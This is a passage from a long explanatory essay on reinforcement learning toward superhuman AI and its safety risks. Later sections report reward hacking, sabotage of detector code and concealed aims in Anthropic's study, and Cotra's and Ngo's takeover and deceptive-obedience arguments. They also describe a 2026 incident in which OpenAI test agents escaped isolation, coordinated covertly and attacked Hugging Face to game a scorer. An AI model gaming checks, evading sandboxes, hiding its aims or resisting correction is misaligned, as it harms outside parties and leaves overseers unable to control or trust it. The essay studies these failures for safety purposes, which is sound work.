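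Calling open-endedness "essential" for superhuman AI is a little too strong, because a system whose discoveries no person could follow would still outperform people, even though it would fail the learnability condition for human observers. The argument therefore shows that open-endedness is necessary for superhuman AI that people can learn from. Open-endedness is not sufficient, either. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow, and say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines distant fields. They look to large pretrained models for the missing breadth.

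### Silver's bet without pretraining

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to use reinforcement learning to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of its senior recruits worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and one of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, was also lead author of the spinning-top paper.

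The clearest public account of Ineffable Intelligence's method comes from an investor, in Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. It describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. This is much more radical than Silver and Sutton's essay, where they expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of independent learning.

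Earlier results show how hard this could be. Without human data, AlphaStar was weaker than StarCraft II's easiest built-in bot, and MuZero never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, small networks trained only on generated programs did learn some structure that helps with text and images. That is encouraging, but such networks are still very far from being useful scientists. Coverage of Ineffable up to September 2026 concerns its money, staff and hardware. For example, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Google's cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The coverage includes no research results, so for now the company is evidence only of what some experienced researchers and investors believe.

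### Mathematics and algorithm discovery

The strongest evidence for superhuman performance outside games comes from fields where a computer can check the answer. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system builds on the promising ones.

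One of AlphaEvolve's targets was multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the formulas, however strange the process that produced them.

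AlphaEvolve shows how useful a reliable evaluator is, but it is weak evidence for reinforcement learning because its search improves the program without changing the language model's weights.

AI has progressed very fast in mathematics since then. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems with checkable answers, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch added its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of that tier. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The second figure is for a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems, but that can't account for a difference this large.

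Other recent results concern open questions, whereas FrontierMath's problems already had answers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several, including a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can break down in finite time, and a proposed Lean proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

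If even a modest share of these results hold up, AI systems have gone beyond what mathematicians had managed on several specific questions, and these methods can do more than reproduce what people know. But nobody outside the companies can tell how often the models failed, or how hard people had tried to solve many of the problems.

Developers also do not disclose how much of these gains comes from reinforcement learning. A new model may differ from the last one in its pretraining data, size, reinforcement learning, software tools and the amount of computing it uses per problem. The results fit Silver and Sutton's prediction, but better pretraining and longer searches could also explain most of the gains.

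### Judging work that a computer can't check

Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can test only part of the work. It can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is worth knowing. Mathematicians also have to choose problems, notice promising connections and decide when to give up, and it may take years to learn whether these judgements were right.

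Silver and Sutton point out that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, but these vary greatly in quality. The strength of a new material is a good reward because a laboratory can test it soon after making the material. They also suggest atmospheric carbon dioxide as a reward for an agent that works on global warming. A single agent's effect on that figure would be far too small and slow to detect, so the reward would mostly reflect what everybody else was doing. The reward for their fitness agent falls between these two in quality. The user's heart rate may improve over a few months, but illness, a new job or the weather could also change it.

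Genewein and colleagues describe a more general difficulty they call the evaluation problem. A system that optimises hard against a fixed test will either reach the maximum score or find the test's flaws. A test for superhuman ability also can't rely on comparing answers with human ones or on people checking every result. Nobody knows how to build a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to a collection of tests of separate skills.

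They consider two solutions. Developers could automate test creation, for example by having models compete in zero-sum games or set problems for each other. This would supply plenty of feedback, but the Go attacks showed that a program can win nearly all of its ordinary games and still have a serious weakness. Developers could instead judge systems by progress on an open-ended goal such as science. That is much closer to what people want, but results are rare and very noisy, so the system would learn slowly.

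Formal checkers have flaws too, even though mathematics is perfectly checkable in principle. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built superhuman poker programs and worked on CICERO, wrote on X in October 2025 that self-play works so well in chess, Go and poker because they are two-player zero-sum games. He said it has had few successes with language models because the real world is messier. In a two-player zero-sum game, the whole objective is to become hard to beat. Being hard to beat doesn't help an agent write a good history of Portugal, and it wasn't enough even in Diplomacy, a board game with seven players.

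This is a strong objection to applying the AlphaZero recipe unchanged outside games. It is weaker against training in which a proposer sets problems and a good checker verifies the solutions, since that doesn't need an opponent. In theorem proving, though, people still had to supply the targets that kept the proposer's problems useful.

### Simulators and slow experience

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a chemistry agent needed as many attempts, each attempt took a week, and the laboratory could run 100 at once, the agent would finish in about 940 years. A pretrained agent should need far fewer attempts than a network with random weights, but the example shows why developers want to replace real experience with simulation.

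Software is a favourable case, since a copy of a code repository behaves just like the original. In most other fields a simulator is only an approximation, and Sutton doubts that approximations will be good enough. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. He and his former student Khurram Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake". So although Sutton is enthusiastic about reinforcement learning, his views count against trying to reach superhuman ability through generated worlds and problems.

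Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. That would make real experience even more important. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only pre-Newtonian science, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a concept of universal gravitation. Silver and Sutton make almost the same argument about a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events in terms of spirits.

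Neither is an experiment, and the recent mathematical results are somewhat at odds with a strict version of the barrier. But mathematics doesn't need observations. If new concepts in physics or biology have to be tested experimentally, progress will depend on how fast reactions run, cells grow and machines move. Genewein and colleagues conclude that improvement could then slow to the pace of empirical science, however much computing power is available.

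Real environments are also unreliable. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that buys goods through a chain of six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. A step can fail because a stock list is out of date or a price request times out. If each step independently gives a correct result with probability δ, the whole chain works with probability δ⁶, which is 53% for δ = 0.9 and 26% for δ = 0.8, even if the agent does everything right.

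This slows learning as well as making deployment harder. Suppose one policy always acts correctly and another does so half the time. In a perfectly reliable environment, they succeed in 100% and 50% of attempts. With δ = 0.8, they succeed in 26% and 13%, and measuring the difference with the same relative precision takes about 18 times as many attempts. Retries would reduce the problem. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba and argue that commercial supply platforms are especially good places to train agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

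### How much one reward can teach

A long task may end in a single pass or fail. The most information that such a result can carry, in bits, depends on the solve rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information on average if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.47 if it succeeds in 10% of attempts and 0.08 if it succeeds in 1%. If an attempt runs to 100,000 tokens, that is at most one hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model the correct next token at every position, and each token that the model didn't predict with certainty provides some information.

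Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimated that moving to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made much the same complaint in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He likened the method to sucking supervision through a straw, because the trainer spreads one final result over every step of a long attempt.

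AlphaGo Zero largely avoided this problem because its search gave the network a detailed target at every move, as well as the final result. Language models trained with GRPO usually have nothing comparable. This underrated difference makes success at Go weaker evidence that similar training would work for long office tasks.

Counting bits doesn't settle the matter, however, because much of the information in pretraining text is trivial, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while a test result shows whether the model's plan worked. Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains in practice. One likely reason is that pretraining had already supplied most of the necessary skills, so a few bits were enough to select among them. The same suspicion underlies the dispute over whether this training creates new abilities. An agent that has to learn something absent from its pretraining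 would need more information from its rewards, and the shortage would be worst in work where each reward takes weeks to arrive.

### From checkable work to everything else

Developers could avoid many of these problems if practice in mathematics and programming made agents better at work that no computer can check. There is reason to expect some of this transfer, because breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and trying another approach are useful in law and history as well as in algebra. SPIRAL's gains in mathematics from playing poker are consistent with this.

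The evidence for this transfer is thin, though, and some results count against it. DeepSeek's training in code and web search, for example, didn't carry over to unfamiliar tools. Almost all of the tests that do show transfer also have answers that a computer can mark, so they measure transfer from one checkable task to another and leave out work that can't be checked this way. A model could become superhuman at proofs while its political judgement stayed at about the same level as after pretraining.

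But superhuman results might not require any single agent to be superhuman. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if each agent levelled off near human ability, a company could run millions of copies, divide large problems among them and exchange results far faster than people can. It is uncertain how well this would work, and they leave open which problems large groups could divide. But it would avoid part of the transfer problem, since the agents would need only ordinary competence in subjects where answers are hard to check.

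### What AlphaGo Zero said about speed

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, it revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated whether a single project might take AI from below human level to far above it very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it might, because a few insights into the design of minds could matter enormously. Hanson expected slower, more widespread progress, with many organisations building up the large stock of specialised knowledge and tools that would give an AI system most of its power.

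In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many centuries, and AlphaGo Zero used none of it, had a simpler design than its predecessor and played better. He added that Go programs had improved faster than he himself would have predicted.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. All of these together had come nowhere near general intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted it was close to being the last one needed.

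The evidence so far favours Yudkowsky on how general a simple method could be, and Hanson on how much content it would need. AlphaZero and MuZero extended one simple method to several games. Language models did this on a larger scale. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning now covers subjects that once had separate programs, and FrontierMath scores rose from near zero to near full marks in 14 months. But these models got their breadth from an enormous stock of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised and AlphaGo Zero did without. Hanson's view is also supported by the thousands of environments and checkers that developers build to train agents, and by the fact that several companies have models of similar strength.

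Progress could still accelerate suddenly, because AI systems can increasingly help with AI research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the historical rate. Training that many people takes years. If AI systems could do the same work, a company could start 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other jobs, or within weeks by installing more hardware. The copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, so the speed-up would be greatest in fields such as software and mathematics, where an experiment is a computation.

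## What unwanted goals and behaviour can such training produce?

An agent can be better than any person at a task and still do something its trainers didn't want. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earned reward more likely, and this can go wrong in three ways. In reward hacking, the agent earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. Third, a model that has learned to cheat at one kind of task can start to misbehave in unrelated situations.

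### Earning the reward without doing the task

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case in which an agent was trained on a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

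Language agents can exploit much more than a points system because they work on real computers. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, pasted the code into its answer and received the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs. Most of it was less dramatic, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want a clever shortcut, which makes it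 hard to decide which shortcuts to punish.

Broken tasks make the problem worse because GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a task is impossible as written because a file is missing. Seven of eight attempts fail honestly and score 0, while one finds the answer key and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest one has −0.125. Everything the model learns from this group favours cheating. If the task were solvable and four honest attempts had also succeeded, the cheating attempt's advantage would be only 0.375, and each honest solution would get the same. A filter like DeepSeek's, which drops tasks that the model fails in every attempt, would keep the impossible task because one attempt scored 1.

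Better checkers and working tasks reduce reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. Earlier examples, such as the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes and the proposer that padded its theorems, also had fairly specific fixes. However, a more capable agent can find flaws that its trainers missed.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Correcting the reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game where the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers wanted the agent to pursue the coin, and it earned 10 points for reaching it and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise them,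 but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

A success rate alone can hide this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up coins that lay in its path and ran past the others. It still got the coin in 59% of test levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

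Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in a way that separates it from plain incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low in the new situation but the first probability is higher:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

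Here τ is the sequence of movements. In tests of the definition on a small grid, one policy kept walking to the square where the goal used to be, and its movements were about 8 million times more probable under the goal-seeking model. Another policy had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, and the test gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Calculating these probabilities for a large language model is not practical, so people have to judge from its behaviour.

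Different parts of one agent can learn different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate estimate of how much reward to expect, much like AlphaGo Zero's two outputs. The estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 trials, away from the spot with the highest estimate.

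In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue the keys themselves, which were only a means to the reward. The same pattern would be more worrying if the means were money, computing power or access to other people's systems.

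### From cheating at tests to sabotage

Both of these failures stay fairly close to the tasks the agent practised. But early in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had deliberately chosen bad training examples, so it was unclear whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

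MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They further trained a pretrained model on invented documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. One trick was to end the test program early with the code that signals success, so that no tests ran. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning in real programming environments from the training of Anthropic's Claude models, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. Finally, they tested the model in situations it had not practised.

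The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When it did, its scores on all their measures of misalignment rose sharply, although nothing in the training had rewarded deception or sabotage. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the work in 12% of attempts. Its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. When they asked the model about its goals, in about half of its responses it reasoned privately about harmful aims and then gave a friendly answer that hid them.

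Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. After the researchers rewarded good behaviour in chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Testing it only in chat would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

Three remedies worked better. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, and the second was to make the safety training more varied, so that it covered agent tasks as well as conversations. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Anthropic's explanation is that cheating tends to go with other kinds of bad conduct in human writing, so a model that learns to cheat against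 its instructions also becomes more like a character who would do those other things. Cheating no longer implies a bad character if the instructions permit it.

The size of that effect is good evidence for the explanation, because the reward and the cheating were nearly unchanged and only their meaning was different. We can't infer from the study how often this happens by itself, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose environments where they would work. Describing the tricks in the prompt instead of in training documents also led to misalignment. The study does show that developers can't treat cheating on programming tests as merely a waste of computing power. Inoculation is also limited, because the model still learns to cheat.

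### What a wider range of tasks changes

Developers who want general agents train them on thousands of tasks, which can reduce goal misgeneralisation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. Each exception breaks the link between the false cue and the reward, and a wide enough set of tasks should break many such links without anyone having to list them.

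But variety helps only if it includes the cue that an agent might follow instead of the intended goal. The original CoinRun levels varied enormously in everything except the position of the coin. In a maze game with the goal near the top right corner, agents kept using its location as a cue until the researchers had spread it over quite a large area. Some cues are present in every environment that a developer builds. For example, the reward always comes from a verifier. Training in more of these environments cannot favour doing the task over doing what the verifier accepts, because wherever the two differ, the agent is rewarded for the second.

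Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a much larger argument on this point in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that pretrains a model and then trains it by human feedback on a very wide range of tasks, until it can do almost any job that people do on a computer. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

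1. To do well on so many tasks, the model has to become good at planning and learn a great deal about the world, including how its trainers think and how they score its work.
2. The trainers make mistakes. They might, for example, give a higher score to a report that hides a failure than to one that admits it.
3. Whenever honesty and a high score conflict, training favours the model that goes for the score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
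4. If the trainers catch a deception and punish it, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive only where they won't notice. Both would earn the same reward from then on.
5. Once the company relies on many copies of the model for work that people can't follow, the copies might do better by their own goals if they took control away from people.

Cotra's conclusion depends on her assumptions that this kind of training is enough to reach such abilities, that companies are racing each other, and that they take only basic safety measures. Experiments now give some support to the first three steps. The model in Anthropic's study pursued the score, and OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting around their instructions. The last step requires a model to have goals that extend well beyond its current task, and neither case demonstrates such goals.

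### What competition adds

Self-play adds other agents, whose behaviour the designer does not choose. In his 2020 essay *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo imagines a large simulated world where agents compete for virtual food. To get more of it, they might learn how their world's physics works, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The designers would care about these skills and not about the food, so they would choose a reward mainly because it encouraged competition and cooperation. Most of the interesting behaviour would then come from the pressure the agents put on each other, and the designers could infer little from the reward about the motives the agents developed.

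Ngo compares this kind of training to human evolution, which took a very long time to produce general abilities and drives. People then need only a few years of learning to do jobs that didn't exist when those abilities evolved. If agents develop in the same way, a short period of training for a real job might not change motives that a long competition had built up. His example is an agent that learned to gather resources for itself because this nearly always helped in the simulation. Its developers then train it to run a company without gathering resources for itself. It could give up the goal, or work out that the best way to gain resources in the long run is to appear obedient for now. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first means removing a goal that training had repeatedly reinforced.

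As a remedy, Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world and heavily rewarding agents for following them, especially when the instructions go against what the agents already want. A commenter on the essay objected that agents might learn to obey as a means to survival and resources, just as the company-running agent did. Ngo replied that the instructions could start much earlier, perhaps a fifth of the way through training, but agreed that the objection was a concern.

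The hide-and-seek experiment supports half of this argument. Competition produced tool use that nobody had rewarded, but the agents had trouble applying it elsewhere. They showed little sign of general skills and none of lasting motives. Today's language agents also differ from the agents Ngo describes, because their general abilities come mostly from pretraining on human text. His argument applies more directly to plans for learning everything from experience, such as Ineffable Intelligence's. Sheth and colleagues add that competition might cause harm even among agents with no bad motives, because they could end up in an equilibrium where each has to harm the others to keep up. Neither they nor Ngo offer experimental evidence for their arguments.

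In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a simpler kind of competition, for an audience's approval. They had a language model write two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read both and each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what each person had thought of the two versions. Another model then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the variant. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%.

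| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but training made false claims more common in five of these six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll in a news story from 78 to 80. The gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated readers, as human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

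El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, appears in the table as a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other changes are small, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen made more misleading sales claims even though its sales barely increased, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind rather than from competition. The experiment suggests that rewarding a model for winning an audience's approval tends to make it somewhat less truthful when the audience can't check the facts.

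### Does the agent come to want its reward?

Much of the worry about these methods depends on whether agents will end up pursuing reward itself. This question is part of the dispute over "Welcome to the Era of Experience". In Silver and Sutton's fitness example, the reward is based on body measurements and adjusted according to the user's satisfaction, which they see as a safety advantage. If an agent were rewarded for making paper clips, they argue, the system could respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources.

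In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way would care about the signals and not about the user. It could improve the signals by making the user healthier, but also by tampering with the sensors, or by deceiving or pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the reward later doesn't solve this, because the adjustment relies on the same human feedback that the agent has learned to influence. An agent that expected a correction would also have a reason to prevent it, since the new reward would lead to less of what it currently wanted. Byrnes accepts that some reward systems produce kindness, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others. But nobody yet knows how to write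 such a reward for a machine, and he thinks Silver and Sutton's scheme isn't one.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had already challenged the premise, often used in arguments of this kind, that an agent trained with reward will want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he points out that reward in most reinforcement learning is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network. The algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the agent need not represent the reward at all. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, and pressing a certain button would give it unlimited reward. If the robot never pressed the button during training, then training has not strengthened button-pressing. A clever robot that had come to care about tidy rooms might even avoid the button, as a person might avoid a drug they know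 would change what they care about.

CoinRun supports Turner's argument, since the agent ran past the coin that would have given it reward. But the result isn't very reassuring, because the agent pursued something else that its trainers didn't want either. Turner's argument also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. It fits a policy that acts on learned habits, but AlphaZero picks its moves by searching for positions with a high predicted result. Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan too, and an agent that chose its plans by predicted reward would be aiming at reward quite directly. Byrnes's criticism is therefore strongest for the kind of agent Silver and Sutton hope to build. Whether current language models aim at reward is an empirical question.

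### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest real case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached its production systems and downloaded private code. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

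Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents mostly wanted to cheat the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They soon worked out the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by other means. The scorer did no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

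Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model produced these counts, and Wijk and colleagues had little time to check them, so the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a high score without doing the task, even though the score would not have changed their weights, because this was a test and not training.

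Rewarding each agent for its own score can't easily explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts to get information for the others, though several had already concluded that their attempts were lost. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. If so, it resembles goal misgeneralisation, because cooperation was associated with reward in training and continued where nobody wanted it.

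The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in. One noted the objection but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. None of the agents tried to alert a person. They still behaved differently from the model in Anthropic's study, which had hidden harmful aims. Most of the deception Wijk and colleagues found targeted the automated scorer and security software, and very little targeted people. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

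OpenAI's evidence suggests that training contributed to this behaviour. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the internal service during training since May. In one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over time. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. The role of impossible tasks is also consistent with how GRPO calculates its updates. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

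None of this establishes what caused the behaviour. OpenAI analysed past runs and did not report a comparison run with the broken tasks removed or the rewards for cheating corrected. Probing may have increased because reward reinforced it, or because the model was becoming more capable and noticed more opportunities. In early tests, OpenAI's normal product instructions and software cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the tendency depended heavily on the setting but doesn't show how it arose.

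Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether they can trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

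## Can people understand and oversee agents trained this way?

Investigations like the one METR wants begin after something has gone wrong. To oversee agents during training, people have to judge the agents' results, follow their reasoning and steer what they practise. These tasks depend on each other. If people can't judge a result, for example, they have to rely more on the reasoning that led to it.

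### When people can't judge the answer

AlphaGo Zero's developers didn't have to understand its moves, because the rules of Go determined who had won. In work without such rules, people often compare two answers and the trainer rewards the one they prefer. Suppose one answer is sound, the other has a hidden flaw, and the person picks the sound one with probability q. If the preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns 0, the sound answer's average lead in reward is

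q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

With q = 0.9 the lead is 0.8. With q = 0.55 it is only 0.1, but random errors average out over many comparisons, so training still favours sound answers. At q = 0.5 the lead is zero, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. If the flawed answer is more convincing, q falls below 0.5 and training favours flawed answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers that a language model wrote before and after training that rewarded it for human approval. The model got no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

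### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using self-play to help a human judge. Two copies of a model would argue for opposing answers in a zero-sum game, and the judge would decide which copy wins.

Debate could help because it is often easier to confirm a flaw than to find one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a person might never find it, but an opposing debater can point to it, and the person then has to check only that step. Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by reading a single argument. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

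*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tests debate with reading comprehension. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained debaters by self-play, which made model judges more accurate. They saw no such improvement when they trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

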